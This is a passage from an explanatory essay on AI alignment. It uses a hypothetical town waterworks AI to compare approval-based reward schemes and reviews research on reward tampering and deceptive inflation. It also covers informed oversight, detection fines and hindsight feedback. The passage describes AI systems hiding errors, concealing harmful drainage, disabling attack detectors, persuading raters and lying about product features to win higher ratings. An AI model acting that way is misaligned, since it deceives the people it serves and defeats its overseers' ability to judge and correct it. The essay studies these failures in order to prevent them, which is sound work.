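where *∇log π(k)* is the adjustment that would make *k* more likely. The distortion splits off into its own term because the agent chose the two actions independently. The last factor is always zero, because probabilities add up to 1 and raising some means lowering others. So the agent learns, on average, as if nobody had tampered with anything.

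This depends on the distortion being the same for every question. The campaign in plan 3 doesn't meet that condition, because it makes residents like the drainage in particular, while a campaign that put them in a better mood about everything would. Uesato and colleagues call actions like the one in plan 3 "self-aggrandizing" and admit their assumption is too strong for many real settings. They suspect some protection remains while these actions are rare.

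The town's numbers partly support this. Suppose many towns use the same AI, and treat the scores as ratings. Residents who haven't been through the campaign rate the plan to campaign and drain at −2, and those who have rate it at 11. If the AI campaigns in 1% of towns, the plan's average rating is −1.87, far below the careful plan's 9. It would overtake the careful plan only if about 85% of towns had been through a campaign. In a single town, though, one successful campaign would affect every survey for years.

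The researchers ran their test in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. Its feedback is stored as the distance between two blocks, which the agent can push or throw.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average game score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Short-sighted, rated on the action it took | 18% | 13.4 |
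| Short-sighted, rated on a separate action | 6% | 13.7 |
| Ordinary, with feedback it couldn't corrupt | 6% | 14.8 |

The detector failed because the agent learned to move both blocks a little at a time. Decoupling reduced tampering to the rate of an agent that had nothing to gain from it and presumably just bumped into the blocks. But most of the improvement came from making the agent short-sighted, as in MONA. Decoupling only reduced tampering from 18% to 6%, or from 26% to 12% with a second learning algorithm. Each figure averages only two training runs, and the ratings came from a network already trained on the true rewards. The task would be harder for a human supervisor, who would have to judge the consequences of actions that the agent never took.

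### Which world without the AI?

The baseline in the envelope story, a world where nobody switches the agent on, would be a poor choice for a waterworks. If the AI has replaced the staff, the taps would soon run dry without it, and thirsty residents would care very little about marsh birds. Suppose only 20% of them would object to draining the wetland openly. Counterfactual approval then gives open drainage 12 points, more than the careful plan, even though the real residents have water.

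A more natural baseline is the town with a human manager. But that manager might have run a campaign for meters. The AI would then get credit for the support of residents whom the campaign would have won over, even though it never took place. Facts alone can't settle which baseline is right, because choosing one means deciding which influences on the town are legitimate.

Farquhar and colleagues prefer to simulate how people would change under a default policy that the designers trust. If that is too difficult, designers can use a rule for how standards usually drift or, if they have no such rule, freeze today's standards. Freezing them gives current-time approval, which is counterfactual approval with the crudest baseline.

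Whichever baseline the town chooses, nobody can survey the people in it. According to the paper, experiments can't measure path-specific effects beyond a single step, so designers need either a simulation or further assumptions. A similar town without the AI would be a useful comparison for the first year or two. After twenty years, many adults will have grown up with the AI, and designers may only be able to guess what those adults would have cared about without it.

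In practice, the AI would use a model of the residents as they would have been without its influence, and it could exploit the model's mistakes. Suppose it considers 1,000 harmful plans and the model wrongly predicts approval for 1% of them. Ten harmful plans then look acceptable, and the AI will choose one of them if it appears to score higher than the careful plan. Under current-time approval, the town could discover the error by voting on the chosen plan, but here the residents whose votes would be needed don't exist.

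### What behaviour cannot reveal

Even a complete record of people's behaviour wouldn't reveal their standards. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) describe a person by a reward function *R* and a *planner* *p*, which turns what the person wants into what they do. An observer sees only the behaviour, *p(R)*. For any behaviour and any reward function, there is a planner that would produce that behaviour from that reward function. Someone who eats cake every day may love cake and be good at getting it, or may hate cake and consistently fail to avoid it.

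Armstrong and Mindermann show that picking the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour doesn't settle what the person wants, because flipping the sign of both the planner and the reward function gives the same behaviour and an explanation about equally simple. Two of the simplest explanations are that the person always wants to do exactly what they are doing, and that they want nothing at all. A believable explanation, with ordinary desires and biases, is probably much more complicated than either.

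In the paper's poker example, Alice has a strong hand, and Bob, who is betting confidently, can beat it only with one unlikely pair of cards. Alice calls, and her call has two believable explanations. She may want the money and be going by the odds, or she may be attracted to Bob, want him to win, and take his confidence as a sign that he will. We would normally watch her play other hands to find out which, but we would interpret those hands using assumptions we already hold about people.

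The same problem arises when someone has interfered with a person's preferences. After the campaign, most residents vote for the drainage, but they would cast the same votes whether their values had changed and they were voting sensibly, or their values were the same and the campaign had overridden their judgement. An AI that thought genuine change very unlikely might still run the campaign if the new values were easy enough to satisfy. If the probability of genuine change were 1%, the campaign would have to score about 1,100 points under the new values to look better than the careful plan. That can't happen in the town, because no plan scores more than 20.

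Counterfactual approval combines the standards residents would have had without the AI with the beliefs they actually have. Nobody has that combination in either situation, so designers have to separate standards from beliefs, and behaviour alone isn't enough to tell them apart. If designers only wanted to predict how people would vote in a world without the AI, they could perhaps do so without knowing why people vote as they do.

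Estimating what people would have approved of without the AI's influence requires what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, about what people are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. RLHF already relies on an assumption about how people's preferences produce their answers. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) describes experiments that try to make people's answers fit that assumption better, for example by rewording the question. This might make the answers easier to interpret, but it is also a way of influencing people, so anyone trying to learn what they would think without influence would have to use it carefully.

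## What if only people who know the facts are asked?

Current-time and counterfactual approval both leave the hidden drainage at 13 points, because they deal with changes in people's standards and do nothing about people's ignorance. *Informed approval* counts only the verdicts of people who know and understand the relevant facts. The town could try to obtain it by briefing residents before surveying them. If *b_true* stands for accurate beliefs about the plan, the share who disapprove becomes

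*d = (1/n) Σ D(sᵢ, b_true)*, summed over everyone in *G*

Suppose the town briefs people after each plan has taken effect, and goes by whatever standards they hold by then.

| Plan | Objections, no briefing | Objections, with briefing | Score, no briefing | Score, with briefing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Careful plan | 5% | 5% | 9 | 9 |
| 2. Open drainage | 80% | 80% | 0 | 0 |
| 3. Campaign | 20% | 20% | 11 | 11 |
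| 4. Out of sight | 10% | 85% | 13 | −2 |
| 5. Ask only those who gain | 15% | 15% | 12 | 12 |
| 6. Water meters | 70% | 50% | 4 | 8 |

Plan 4 drops from first place to last. The briefing doesn't affect plan 3, which works by changing values, or plan 5, whose farmers and firms already knew the facts. Opposition to the meters falls because some residents had wrongly assumed that everyone's bills would go up. The AI still drains the wetland, and the people who benefit know the facts and approve.

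An example from Carroll and colleagues has the same two cases. Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. In training, the assistant learned that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than urging her to eat well. If it soothed her with false reassurance, she would object again once she learned the facts. If it led her to care less about her health, she could know all the facts about diet and still be satisfied.

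### What evaluators cannot see

*When Your AIs Deceive You*, the source of the earlier example about hidden error messages, defines two errors that evaluators can make when they see only part of what happened. Let *G* be the true value of a course of events, and *G_obs* the value evaluators would give it based on what they see. The *overestimation error* is *G_obs − G* and the *underestimation error* is *G − G_obs*, with either set to zero if it would be negative. Ordinary RLHF treats ratings as if the evaluators had seen everything, so it favours the policy with the highest average *G_obs*.

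The paper compares that policy with the one that is truly best:

- *Deceptive inflation* means that the agent's policy has a higher average overestimation error than the best policy, and also looks better to evaluators.
- *Overjustification* means that the agent's policy has a lower average underestimation error than the best policy, but is truly worse. The paper compares this to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting going through last week's work, which leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

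Suppose any given state of the world always looks the same to the evaluators. The paper proves that if RLHF ranks a suboptimal policy above an optimal one, the suboptimal policy must show at least one of these failures.

The installer example shows how deceptive inflation arises. The agent first installs a driver, which is worth 1 point, and then tries a second program, which works half the time. The total is 11 if the second program works, −4 if it visibly fails, and −5 if it fails and the agent hides the error. An agent that logs everything averages (11 − 4)/2 = 3.5, and one that hides errors averages (11 − 5)/2 = 3. But an evaluator who sees only the driver's success message can't tell whether the agent hid a failure or stopped after the driver, for a total of 1. If she thinks these equally likely, she values the log at −2. Hiding errors then appears to average (11 − 2)/2 = 4.5, more than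 logging everything, so RLHF selects it.

The paper's second example bears on whether the person judging the agent should be more suspicious. The usual log reports only failures, so a blank log could mean either that a program installed successfully or that the agent never tried. Installation again works half the time. Success is worth 5, failure −1, and skipping the job 0. The agent can also produce a long log that proves success, but nobody wants to read it, so success with the long log is worth only 4.

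| Agent's choice | True value | Value to a trusting evaluator | Value to a suspicious evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Install with the usual log | 2 | 1.75 | −0.25 |
| Install with the long log | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Skip the job | 0 | 4.5 | 0.5 |

The trusting evaluator thinks 90% of blank logs mean success, so she gets an agent that skips the job and is still credited with doing it. The suspicious evaluator, who puts the figure at 10%, gets an agent that gives her an excessive amount of text. Installing with the usual log is the best option, but skipping the job looks better at every level of trust. In the town, suspicious residents could get an AI that digs up streets to show that it is repairing the mains, when it could have relined them from inside.

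The researchers also tried telling the learning algorithm what the evaluator believes when she sees each log. In four settings with simulated evaluators, ordinary RLHF never found the best policy. The corrected version found it in three, though the researchers attributed one of those successes to luck. The correction can fail because some ratings don't contain the necessary information. If the second program installs successfully, the log looks the same whether or not the agent suppressed error messages, so ratings can't be used to work out how the evaluator would value each case separately. In practice, designers would also have to work out what each evaluator believes.

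### Knowing what the agent knows

Residents understood the weak study of the wetland's recovery perfectly, and it still persuaded them to consent. They need to know everything the AI knows that bears on their verdict, not just understand what it shows them. Christiano calls the problem of giving evaluators this knowledge *informed oversight*.

Using a cleverer overseer doesn't solve the problem. Arbital's *Informed oversight* considers a strong overseer who rates the actions of a weaker agent. Rating works if the agent can't estimate an action's true value better than the overseer can. But the agent may have had thoughts that the overseer never had. In one example, the agent solves a Sudoku puzzle that has many solutions and hands over part of its answer. The overseer can also solve the puzzle, but will probably reach a different solution, and so can't tell whether the agent's part belongs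 to any valid one.

Christiano's first example was art. An overseer wants original pictures, and the agent, which has learned from a huge number of pictures, copies one that the overseer has never seen. The overseer needs to know about that particular picture to catch the copying, and better taste wouldn't help. His later example was computer security. Someone wants an AI to protect a computer and rewards it whenever there is no sign of an attack. The AI can earn this reward by disabling whatever would reveal an attack. Watching all the data that passes through the computer wouldn't be enough to catch this, because a harmful sequence of bits looks much like a harmless one to somebody who doesn't know what it does.

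A comment on the Arbital page distinguishes between such cases. The agent can justify its Sudoku answer by showing the rest of the solution, so an overseer can reward it for doing so. A short proof can show that a picture is a copy, but not that it is original. An overseer judging the picture therefore needs arguments *against* the agent's action, which the agent has little reason to supply.

In *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, Saunders discusses Christiano's suggestion to reward the agent for the overseer's rating plus a measure of how informative its explanation is. Saunders points out that this fails when a good explanation lowers the rating. In the town, an honest account of the hidden drainage lowers the AI's rating by 15 points, so it stays quiet unless the bonus is larger than that. Suppose the town offers 16 points for a full explanation of the drainage, but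 only 4 for the careful plan, because there is less to explain. Draining the wetland and explaining it scores 14, while draining it silently scores 13, as does the careful plan. The AI therefore drains the wetland and explains it fully. The Arbital comment similarly warns that an agent rewarded in this way will choose actions that are rich in information.

*Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight* proposes fining the AI for forbidden actions. The overseer only needs to detect them some of the time, as long as the fine is inversely proportional to the chance of detection. This is Bentham's principle that a less certain punishment must be more severe. Hidden drainage scores 4 points more than the careful plan, so if inspectors discover it 1% of the time, a fine of more than 400 points removes the advantage.

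This solution works well when the chance of detection is known and fixed. But an AI that reduced the chance to 0.1% would cut the expected penalty from a 400-point fine to 0.4 points. Training on such rare fines is also unreliable. Even with a 1% chance of detection, if the AI tried the drainage 100 times in training, there would be about a 37% chance that the inspectors never caught it, and it would learn that the drainage carried no penalty.

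### Helpers that inform and helpers that mislead

Designers can also use a second AI to find the relevant facts and show them to the evaluators. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, gave people an AI assistant to help them check the factual accuracy of AI-written text. The assistant improved their accuracy, but they relied on it too much when it displayed its verdict, explanation and confidence. Their trust was more appropriate when it showed them only search results and evidence. For the town, this suggests giving residents photographs and gauge readings, with as little commentary as possible.

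But evidence alone may be hard to interpret, and people may then do better with two opposing commentaries than with one. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge claims about COVID-19 with the help of either a debate between two AI systems or a single AI adviser. Debate improved accuracy by about 10% relative to the single adviser. The benefit was around 15% for people who began with mainstream beliefs but only 5% for sceptics, whose beliefs were furthest from the evidence.

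Informed oversight needs arguments against an action, and debate can supply them if the opponent knows enough to make them. An opposing AI that had never seen the waterworks' gauges couldn't tell residents about a drainage that only the gauges showed.

Explanations can also do harm. Danry and colleagues (2025) showed people news headlines with AI-written explanations of why each was true or false. Deceptive explanations changed people's beliefs more than honest ones did, and they increased belief in false headlines more than a wrong verdict alone did. People found explanations with invalid logic less credible, which gives some protection against clumsy deception. It did not protect the evaluators in the study by Wen and colleagues, who approved wrong answers because a model argued for them well.

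### Refusing what nobody understands

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, suggested to Christiano in an online discussion that an overseer could give a low rating to any action whose reason the overseer can't understand. This would limit the AI to actions its overseer could follow, but Christiano planned to use AI to make overseers more capable over time, so the limit would rise. Dai added that the AI could attach an explanation to each action as a hint.

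Christiano replied that some actions work for reasons that are very hard to discover, and that an AI under this rule could never take them. By the time overseers were capable enough to understand one such action, the AI would know of others that were even harder to understand. In medicine, for example, surgeons have used general anaesthetics since the 1840s, and researchers still disagree about how they work.

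Dai asked why the overseer couldn't approve such an action on the grounds that it had worked in the past. Christiano answered that this brings back the original problem, since the AI may know why an action that looked good wasn't good. Suppose the waterworks AI finds that varying the water pressure in an odd pattern at night halves the number of burst pipes reported, and no engineer can say why. The pattern might protect the pipes, or it might stop the sensors from reporting bursts. Engineers who went only by the reports would approve it either way.

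It is also unclear what the rule requires, because every action has some effects nobody understands. Dai suggested that overseers ask how much they would approve of an action if they had thought of it themselves. Christiano thought this was too generous. People who devise a sophisticated plan usually know why it works, unless they were lucky or found it with a powerful search. Someone who gets the same plan from an AI may not know why it works.

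How much is lost by following the rule depends on the job. A town can probably manage without unexplained methods of controlling water pressure, but a laboratory that uses AI to look for new drugs would lose many of the discoveries it wanted the AI to make.

The rule also penalises confusion, so an AI gains from anything that makes people feel less confused. People are poor judges of their own understanding. Rozenblit and Keil found in 2002 that people thought they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets much better than they did, and lowered their estimates of their understanding after trying to explain how the devices worked.

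*Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner and colleagues, 2024) describes training a language model to write solutions to maths problems that a weaker model could check. In some rounds the model had to write correct solutions, and in others wrong ones that the checker would accept. As training went on, people with limited time became better at judging the correct solutions and worse at judging the deliberately wrong ones.

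A better test of understanding would ask residents to predict something, such as how deep the water in the wetland will be next summer. Residents who only felt they understood would do badly. But whoever wrote the questions would need to know which effects mattered, and an AI that knew the questions in advance could teach residents only the answers.

### What facts do to the people who learn them

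Designers can also write the informed person into the scoring rule. One of the eight objectives that Carroll and colleagues compare is *privileged reward*, in which one chosen state of the person, *θ̂*, rates every step:

*U = Σ R_θ̂(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)*, summed from *t* = 0 to *H* − 1

For informed approval, *θ̂* would be the state of a person who knows all the relevant facts. As with initial reward, the AI gains nothing by changing the real person's ratings. This objective could also distinguish Bob from Diana, whom the earlier objectives treated alike. If Bob knew that the conspiracy theories were false, he would presumably want the AI to leave him alone, and if Diana knew how much better she would feel, she might want the nudge to exercise. But Diana may already know this and still not want to leave the couch. In that case, designers who choose the energetic Diana as *θ̂* are choosing her mainly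 for her values rather than her knowledge.

Philosophers have debated a similar idea for decades, as an account of what is good for a person. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt called a desire rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which the person repeatedly and vividly pictures the relevant facts. In *Moral Realism* (1986), Peter Railton asked what a fully informed version of a person would want the actual person to want. His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk. He doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him feel worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want his actual self to want clear fluids.

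Railton's version suits the town better. Residents who already knew that their water was safe would see no point in paying to test it. But if they were asked what they would want for themselves as they really are, without that knowledge, they would probably want the tests. A survey of informed residents therefore has to ask them to judge on behalf of people who know less.

Connie Rosati objected in 1995 that full information could change a person so much that the informed version would have no obvious authority over the actual one. David Sobel had raised a related worry in 1994, that a fully informed self might see ordinary life as we would see life after a severe brain injury, and might even conclude that the actual self would be better off dead. People may also be able to learn some facts only by experience.

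A defender of informed approval could reply that an hour's briefing on water won't change what a person values. This seems right for a table of water charges. It is less convincing for the wetland, because a resident who spends an afternoon learning how marsh birds raise their young may start to care about them. The formula at the start of this section replaces a person's beliefs and leaves their standards alone, but here replacing the resident's beliefs risks changing her standards too. She might want to keep the new concern, so the change needn't be manipulation, but the briefing would still have helped to produce the standards by which she judges the plan.

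The order in which people learn the facts can also matter. A resident who reads about the birds before the savings may see the drainage as a loss that the savings partly make up for, while one who reads about the savings first may see the harm to the birds as acceptable. Anyone defending a full-information theory has to decide which of them is better informed, although both know the same facts.

Wording alone can change which option most people choose. In a 1981 experiment, Tversky and Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600 people. One programme had a certain result and the other was a gamble. When the certain result was described as 200 people being saved, 72% chose it. When the same result was described, just as accurately, as 400 people dying, only 22% did.

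So whoever writes the town's briefing has some control over the verdict, even if it is accurate. An independent ecologist has no reason to slant the briefing, but she may not know what the AI has done. The AI knows, but it gains from every resident it wins over. The town could limit the slant by having each plan's opponents write half of the briefing. However, they could warn people only about dangers they had heard of.

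Control over the wording matters most when opinion is close. The hidden drainage would beat the careful plan only if a briefing cut objections from 85% to below 30%, which honest wording is unlikely to do. The meters would beat it if objections fell from 50% to below 45%, which means winning over just over 500 of the 10,000 adults. Telling them that meters lower the bills of six homes in ten, instead of telling them that meters raise the bills of the other four, might be enough.

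## What if people are asked after they have seen the results?

A briefing can tell residents that water meters lower most bills, but it can't tell them how they will feel about a meter after living with one for a year. *Hindsight approval* counts the verdicts people give after they have seen or lived with a plan's results. If the town holds its survey at time *T*, the share who disapprove is

*d = (1/n) Σ D(sᵢ(T), bᵢ(T))*, summed over everyone in *G*

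Here *sᵢ(T)* and *bᵢ(T)* are person *i*'s standards and beliefs at time *T*. Residents can draw on more experience than in any earlier survey, but the AI has also had until *T* to influence everything in the formula.

Suppose opposition to the meters drops from 70% to 10% once people have lived with them.

| Plan | Original score | Score in hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Careful plan | 9 | 9 |
| 2. Open drainage | 0 | 0 |
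| 3. Campaign | 11 | 11 |
| 4. Out of sight | 13 | −2 if the damage has surfaced, 13 if not |
| 5. Ask only those who gain | 12 | 12 |
| 6. Water meters | 4 | 16 |

Under hindsight approval, the AI installs the meters, making this the first of the four remedies that saves the wetland. It works only because the town happens to have a plan that saves more money than the drainage and that people grow to like. If the meters were not an option, the AI would drain the wetland secretly if the chance of discovery before the survey was below about 7%. Otherwise it would drain the wetland and survey only the people who gain.

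### Ratings that come too early

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), short for "reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation", studies people who consult a chatbot and then make a decision. The value of the chatbot's advice depends on what happens after the decision, but ordinary RLHF collects the rating when the conversation ends. The rating therefore includes a guess about how the decision will turn out, and the chatbot has influenced that guess throughout the conversation.

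Suppose the conversation ends at step *k*. Liang and colleagues define its true value to the user as

*U = Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ; θ)*, summed from *t = k* to *k + N*

where *sₜ* is the state of the world, *aₜ* is what the user does, *θ* is what the user wants, and *γ* is a number below 1 that makes later steps count for less. Nobody knows *U* when the conversation ends, but there are two ways to estimate it:

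- The *foresight value* is the average of *U* over the states of the world that the user considers likely after the conversation.
- The *hindsight value* is the average of *U* over the states that a separate model of the world considers likely.

If the chatbot falsely says that a television has 8K resolution, the foresight value rises because the customer believes it. The hindsight value doesn't change as long as the separate model never reads the conversation.

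A rating can cover only so many steps. Liang and colleagues prove that if it covers the first *N*, the estimated difference in value between two policies is wrong by at most

*γᴺ⁺¹(r_max − r_min)/(1 − γ)*

where *r_max* and *r_min* are the highest and lowest possible rewards for a step. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1. With *γ* at 0.9, fifty steps of hindsight leave an error of at most 0.05, on a total that can't exceed 10. With *γ* at 0.99, the error could be 60 on a total of up to 100. The guarantee is therefore strong for someone buying a television and weak for a town that cares about the distant future. The proof also assumes that *θ* never changes, so it doesn't cover results that alter what people want.

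### Satisfied customers with the wrong television

In the main experiments, a chatbot helps a customer choose between three products, such as televisions or laptops. The chatbot sees each product's price and eight features, though some entries are marked "not specified". The customer has one essential requirement, such as 8K resolution, but can't see the features. In two other settings, the chatbot recommends restaurants or online courses.

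A larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, simulated the customers. Each simulated customer talked to the chatbots of two rival stores, decided what to buy, and said which store's service it preferred. In the hindsight versions, the customer learned how its purchase had turned out before giving its preference. *Partial* hindsight provided limited information, such as whether the product had the required feature, and *oracle* hindsight provided all of it. The researchers used 10,000 of these comparisons to train each of two small chatbots.

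True utility is 0 if the customer buys nothing and −1 if the product lacks the required feature. If the product has it, utility is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price the customer paid, so the best possible purchase scores 1. The first version of *RLHS* (2025) gives these results for one of the chatbots, Llama-2-7B, under two training algorithms, with satisfaction on a scale from −1 to 1:

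| Customers' feedback | Satisfaction (PPO) | True utility (PPO) | Satisfaction (DPO) | True utility (DPO) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| Partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| Oracle hindsight | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.23 |

With immediate feedback, satisfaction rose throughout training while true utility fell. A utility of −0.71 means that at least 71% of the customers bought a product without the feature they needed, yet they were almost perfectly satisfied. The chatbot had learned to claim that products had features they lacked. Satisfaction was much lower after hindsight training, as one would expect when a chatbot sometimes has to say that nothing in the shop is suitable. The restaurant and course settings showed the same conflict, and hindsight training raised utility there too.

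Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people online, assigned each a requirement, and had them shop with a version of the other chatbot, Llama-3-8B. Half used a version trained on immediate feedback and half one trained with partial hindsight. Buyers rated the service, learned whether the product met their requirement, then rated the service again and could return the product.

| | Immediate feedback | Partial hindsight |
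|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first row is the most worrying for ordinary RLHF. People liked the two chatbots about equally until they learned what they had bought, so no survey at the end of the conversation would have shown which one was misleading them.

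This is good evidence that hindsight exposes false claims about facts. But the study took about five minutes and participants didn't take a television home, so it doesn't show how people judge a result after living with it. The researchers had also told participants what to want, so their standards could not change.

Even with fixed standards, people with partial hindsight could miss that another option was better. In one conversation, the customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks. The shop had two that qualified, at $950 and $770. The chatbot recommended the $950 one and said it was the only one that qualified. The customer bought it, and its racks were adjustable. A customer who learns only about the product they bought cannot find out that they overpaid by $180. Similarly, residents who have lived with the careful plan for ten years know what their bills were, but not what the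 meters would have saved them.

### Outcomes from an imperfect simulator

Waiting for real outcomes is slow, and some outcomes are too harmful to try out on people. RLHS therefore uses a model to simulate them. Liang and colleagues argue that the simulation can help even if it is inaccurate, because its mistakes don't depend on what the chatbot said.

Suppose the simulator is wrong 20% of the time about whether a television has 8K resolution. The simulated customer then finds 8K resolution 80% of the time when an honest chatbot recommends a television that has it, and 20% of the time when a dishonest chatbot recommends one that doesn't. The honest chatbot still earns the better rating, and a more persuasive lie wouldn't change either figure. If the simulator were given the conversation and treated the chatbot's claims as true, both chatbots could earn the same rating.

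This argument holds only if the simulator is about equally wrong about every option. If it consistently overrates one brand, the chatbot will learn to recommend that brand without lying. In the town, a simulator that wrongly predicted that drained wetlands recover within a year would reward draining them every time. The shopping experiments don't test this well because, according to the first version's description, the system gave customers the true facts about their purchases.

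The simulated person also has to be realistic. To check this, Liang and colleagues showed each of ten training scenarios to 30 people. The model preferred the same store as the majority of people in all ten scenarios, and its purchasing decisions matched people's 95% of the time. But a model that agreed with the majority only 75% of the time would still agree in all ten scenarios about 6% of the time.

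Language models may also be unable to play people who hold mistaken beliefs. In *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026), models played students with a particular misconception. Feedback aimed at that misconception changed their answers hardly any more than feedback aimed at a different one. They tended to drop the misconception after any feedback and solve the problem afresh. Simulated residents might give up false beliefs about the wetland much faster than real ones would, and a designer would then overestimate how well hindsight works.

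There is little evidence that simulators can predict large social consequences. *Beyond Reactive Safety* (2025) describes asking a language model for advice in a disguised version of the Volkswagen emissions scandal. The model's first answer missed the danger, but after a simulation of the consequences, its answer warned of legal and reputational harm. This is a single case, and the scandal was probably in the model's training data, so the model might have recognised it without the names.

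### Seeing the outcome and being affected by it

Rating a plan by its real outcomes avoids the simulator's errors. It also reduces the need for informed oversight, since residents don't have to understand a plan to notice that their taps have run dry. But the plan then affects the raters before they rate it.

In his advice on designing rewards, Christiano noted that overseers can carry out an action and observe its short-term effects before they rate it, which helps them predict its long-term effects. But he also said that the first defence against an action meant to corrupt the rating is to inspect it before anyone carries it out. Overseers can't follow both pieces of advice for the same rating. MONA's overseers follow the second and judge each step before they know its outcome.

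Inspecting an action before it is carried out is clearly safer when the action might be an attack on the evaluators. If the AI's plan is to frighten residents into approving, they will already be frightened when they are surveyed afterwards. Waiting to see the results is better when the action only has unexpected side effects, but designers often don't know which kind of action they are dealing with.

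Feedback given in hindsight also comes too late to prevent irreversible harm. The river plan puts lead into some homes' water, which can permanently impair children's development, and the effects may not show until the children have been at school for some years. A very low rating then might teach the AI not to do the same in another town, but it wouldn't help these children. Christiano suggested that simulations would be especially useful for rare decisions with very high stakes. That seems right, although simulators also have the least data on rare events.

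A longer wait gives slow damage time to appear, but it also gives the AI more time to influence people. To see how the two effects combine, suppose the hidden drainage has a 10% chance of being discovered each year. If it is discovered, 85% of residents would object at first, but the AI runs a quiet campaign that lowers this figure by 5 percentage points a year. If it stays hidden, 10% object as before. We ignore the cost of the campaign.

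| Years until the survey | Chance the damage has surfaced | Objections if it has | AI's expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 80% | 11.6 |
| 3 | 27% | 70% | 9.7 |
| 6 | 47% | 55% | 8.8 |
| 10 | 65% | 35% | 9.7 |
| 15 | 79% | 10% | 13.0 |

The careful plan scores 9, so it beats the hidden drainage only if the town waits between five and seven years to survey residents. An earlier survey would miss the damage, and by the time of a later one, residents would have stopped minding it. To find this window, the designers would need to know how fast the damage would surface and how fast the AI could change people's minds, and the AI could alter both. If the AI's campaign were faster, there might be no such window.

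### Learning or getting used to it

Even without a campaign, later approval is hard to interpret. The briefing cut opposition to the meters from 70% to 50%, and living with them cut it to 10%. The further drop might come from things residents couldn't learn from a briefing, such as how little trouble a meter is. Residents might also have come to care more about saving water, or they might have stopped resenting something they can't get rid of. The meters score 16 whichever explanation is right.

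The philosopher Jon Elster wrote about the last possibility in *Sour Grapes* (1983), which takes its title from the fable of a fox that can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster called preferences *adaptive* when people stop wanting what they can't have, through a process they neither choose nor notice. He suggested that we can often tell adaptation from learning by restoring the missing option. People who only adapted will tend to want it again, while people who learned something will tend to keep their new view.

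The town could try this by offering to remove anyone's meter for free. If most residents kept theirs, they probably didn't approve of the meters just out of resignation. The test isn't conclusive, though, because people often prefer whatever they already have.

Adaptation isn't always bad. Donald Bruckner argued in 2009 that an adaptive preference can be worth pursuing if the person endorses it on reflection. Someone who comes to love gardening after they can no longer climb mountains has not been wronged. The case is different if an AI removes the alternatives and then gets a higher score because people have adjusted to losing them.

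Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) offers another way to decide when later approval should count. Parfit pointed out that some desires, but not all, are conditional on their own persistence. I may want to swim when the moon rises, but only if I still feel like it then. A resident's dislike of meters is probably conditional in this way, so if she stops minding them, nothing is lost by her original standards. But she probably wants the marsh birds to survive even if she stops caring about them, so her later indifference doesn't answer her earlier objection.

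Parfit also imagined someone offering to inject you with an addictive drug. It gives no pleasure, but you would wake every morning with a powerful desire for another dose, and you would always have a free supply. Your life would contain many more strong, satisfied desires, yet few people would accept the offer. This is a problem for any score that counts satisfied desires regardless of where they came from.

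Carroll and colleagues call the corresponding objective for a DR-MDP *final reward*:

*U = Σ R_θ_H(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)*, summed from *t* = 0 to *H* − 1

Every step receives the rating that the person would give it in their final state, *θ_H*. The idea is that people's judgement generally improves over time, so it is best to ask them in retrospect. Carroll and colleagues object that ignoring the person's earlier evaluations gives the AI "carte blanche" to influence people.

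Bob's case shows how much worse final reward can be than real-time reward. Under real-time reward, the AI gained from turning him into a conspiracy theorist only after three steps, but under final reward it gains after one. The influenced Bob rates that step +100 in hindsight, while the natural Bob gives +10 if the AI leaves him alone. Diana's ratings are the same, so the AI nudges her off the couch just as quickly.

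Carroll and colleagues suggest that ordinary RLHF for chatbots resembles final reward, because raters judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have flattered or intimidated them. Liang and colleagues criticise these ratings for coming before the consequences of the advice, but the ratings may also come too late, because the chatbot has already tried to persuade the rater.

### The Stockholm congestion charge

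Public support for Stockholm's road charge rose after it took effect. The city charged drivers for crossing into or out of its centre during a trial from January to July 2006, and traffic across the boundary fell by about a fifth. In polls shortly before the trial, only about a third of residents supported the charge, but 53% voted to keep it in a referendum that September. The charge became permanent in 2007, and support in polls was around 70% by 2011.

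These figures are not perfectly comparable, because polls sample residents while a referendum counts only people who vote. The 53% yes vote also excludes blank ballots, and including them lowers it to about 51%. Several surrounding municipalities held their own votes, and about 60% of voters there said no. Still, a rise from a third to more than two thirds is too large to be explained by how people were counted.

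Some of the change looks like learning, which is what asking people afterwards is supposed to capture. Schuitema, Steg and Forward reported in 2010 that people thought the charge had reduced congestion, pollution and parking problems more than they had expected, and had cost them less. But people who have come to accept a policy may also describe its effects more generously, so their approval could partly explain their improved beliefs.

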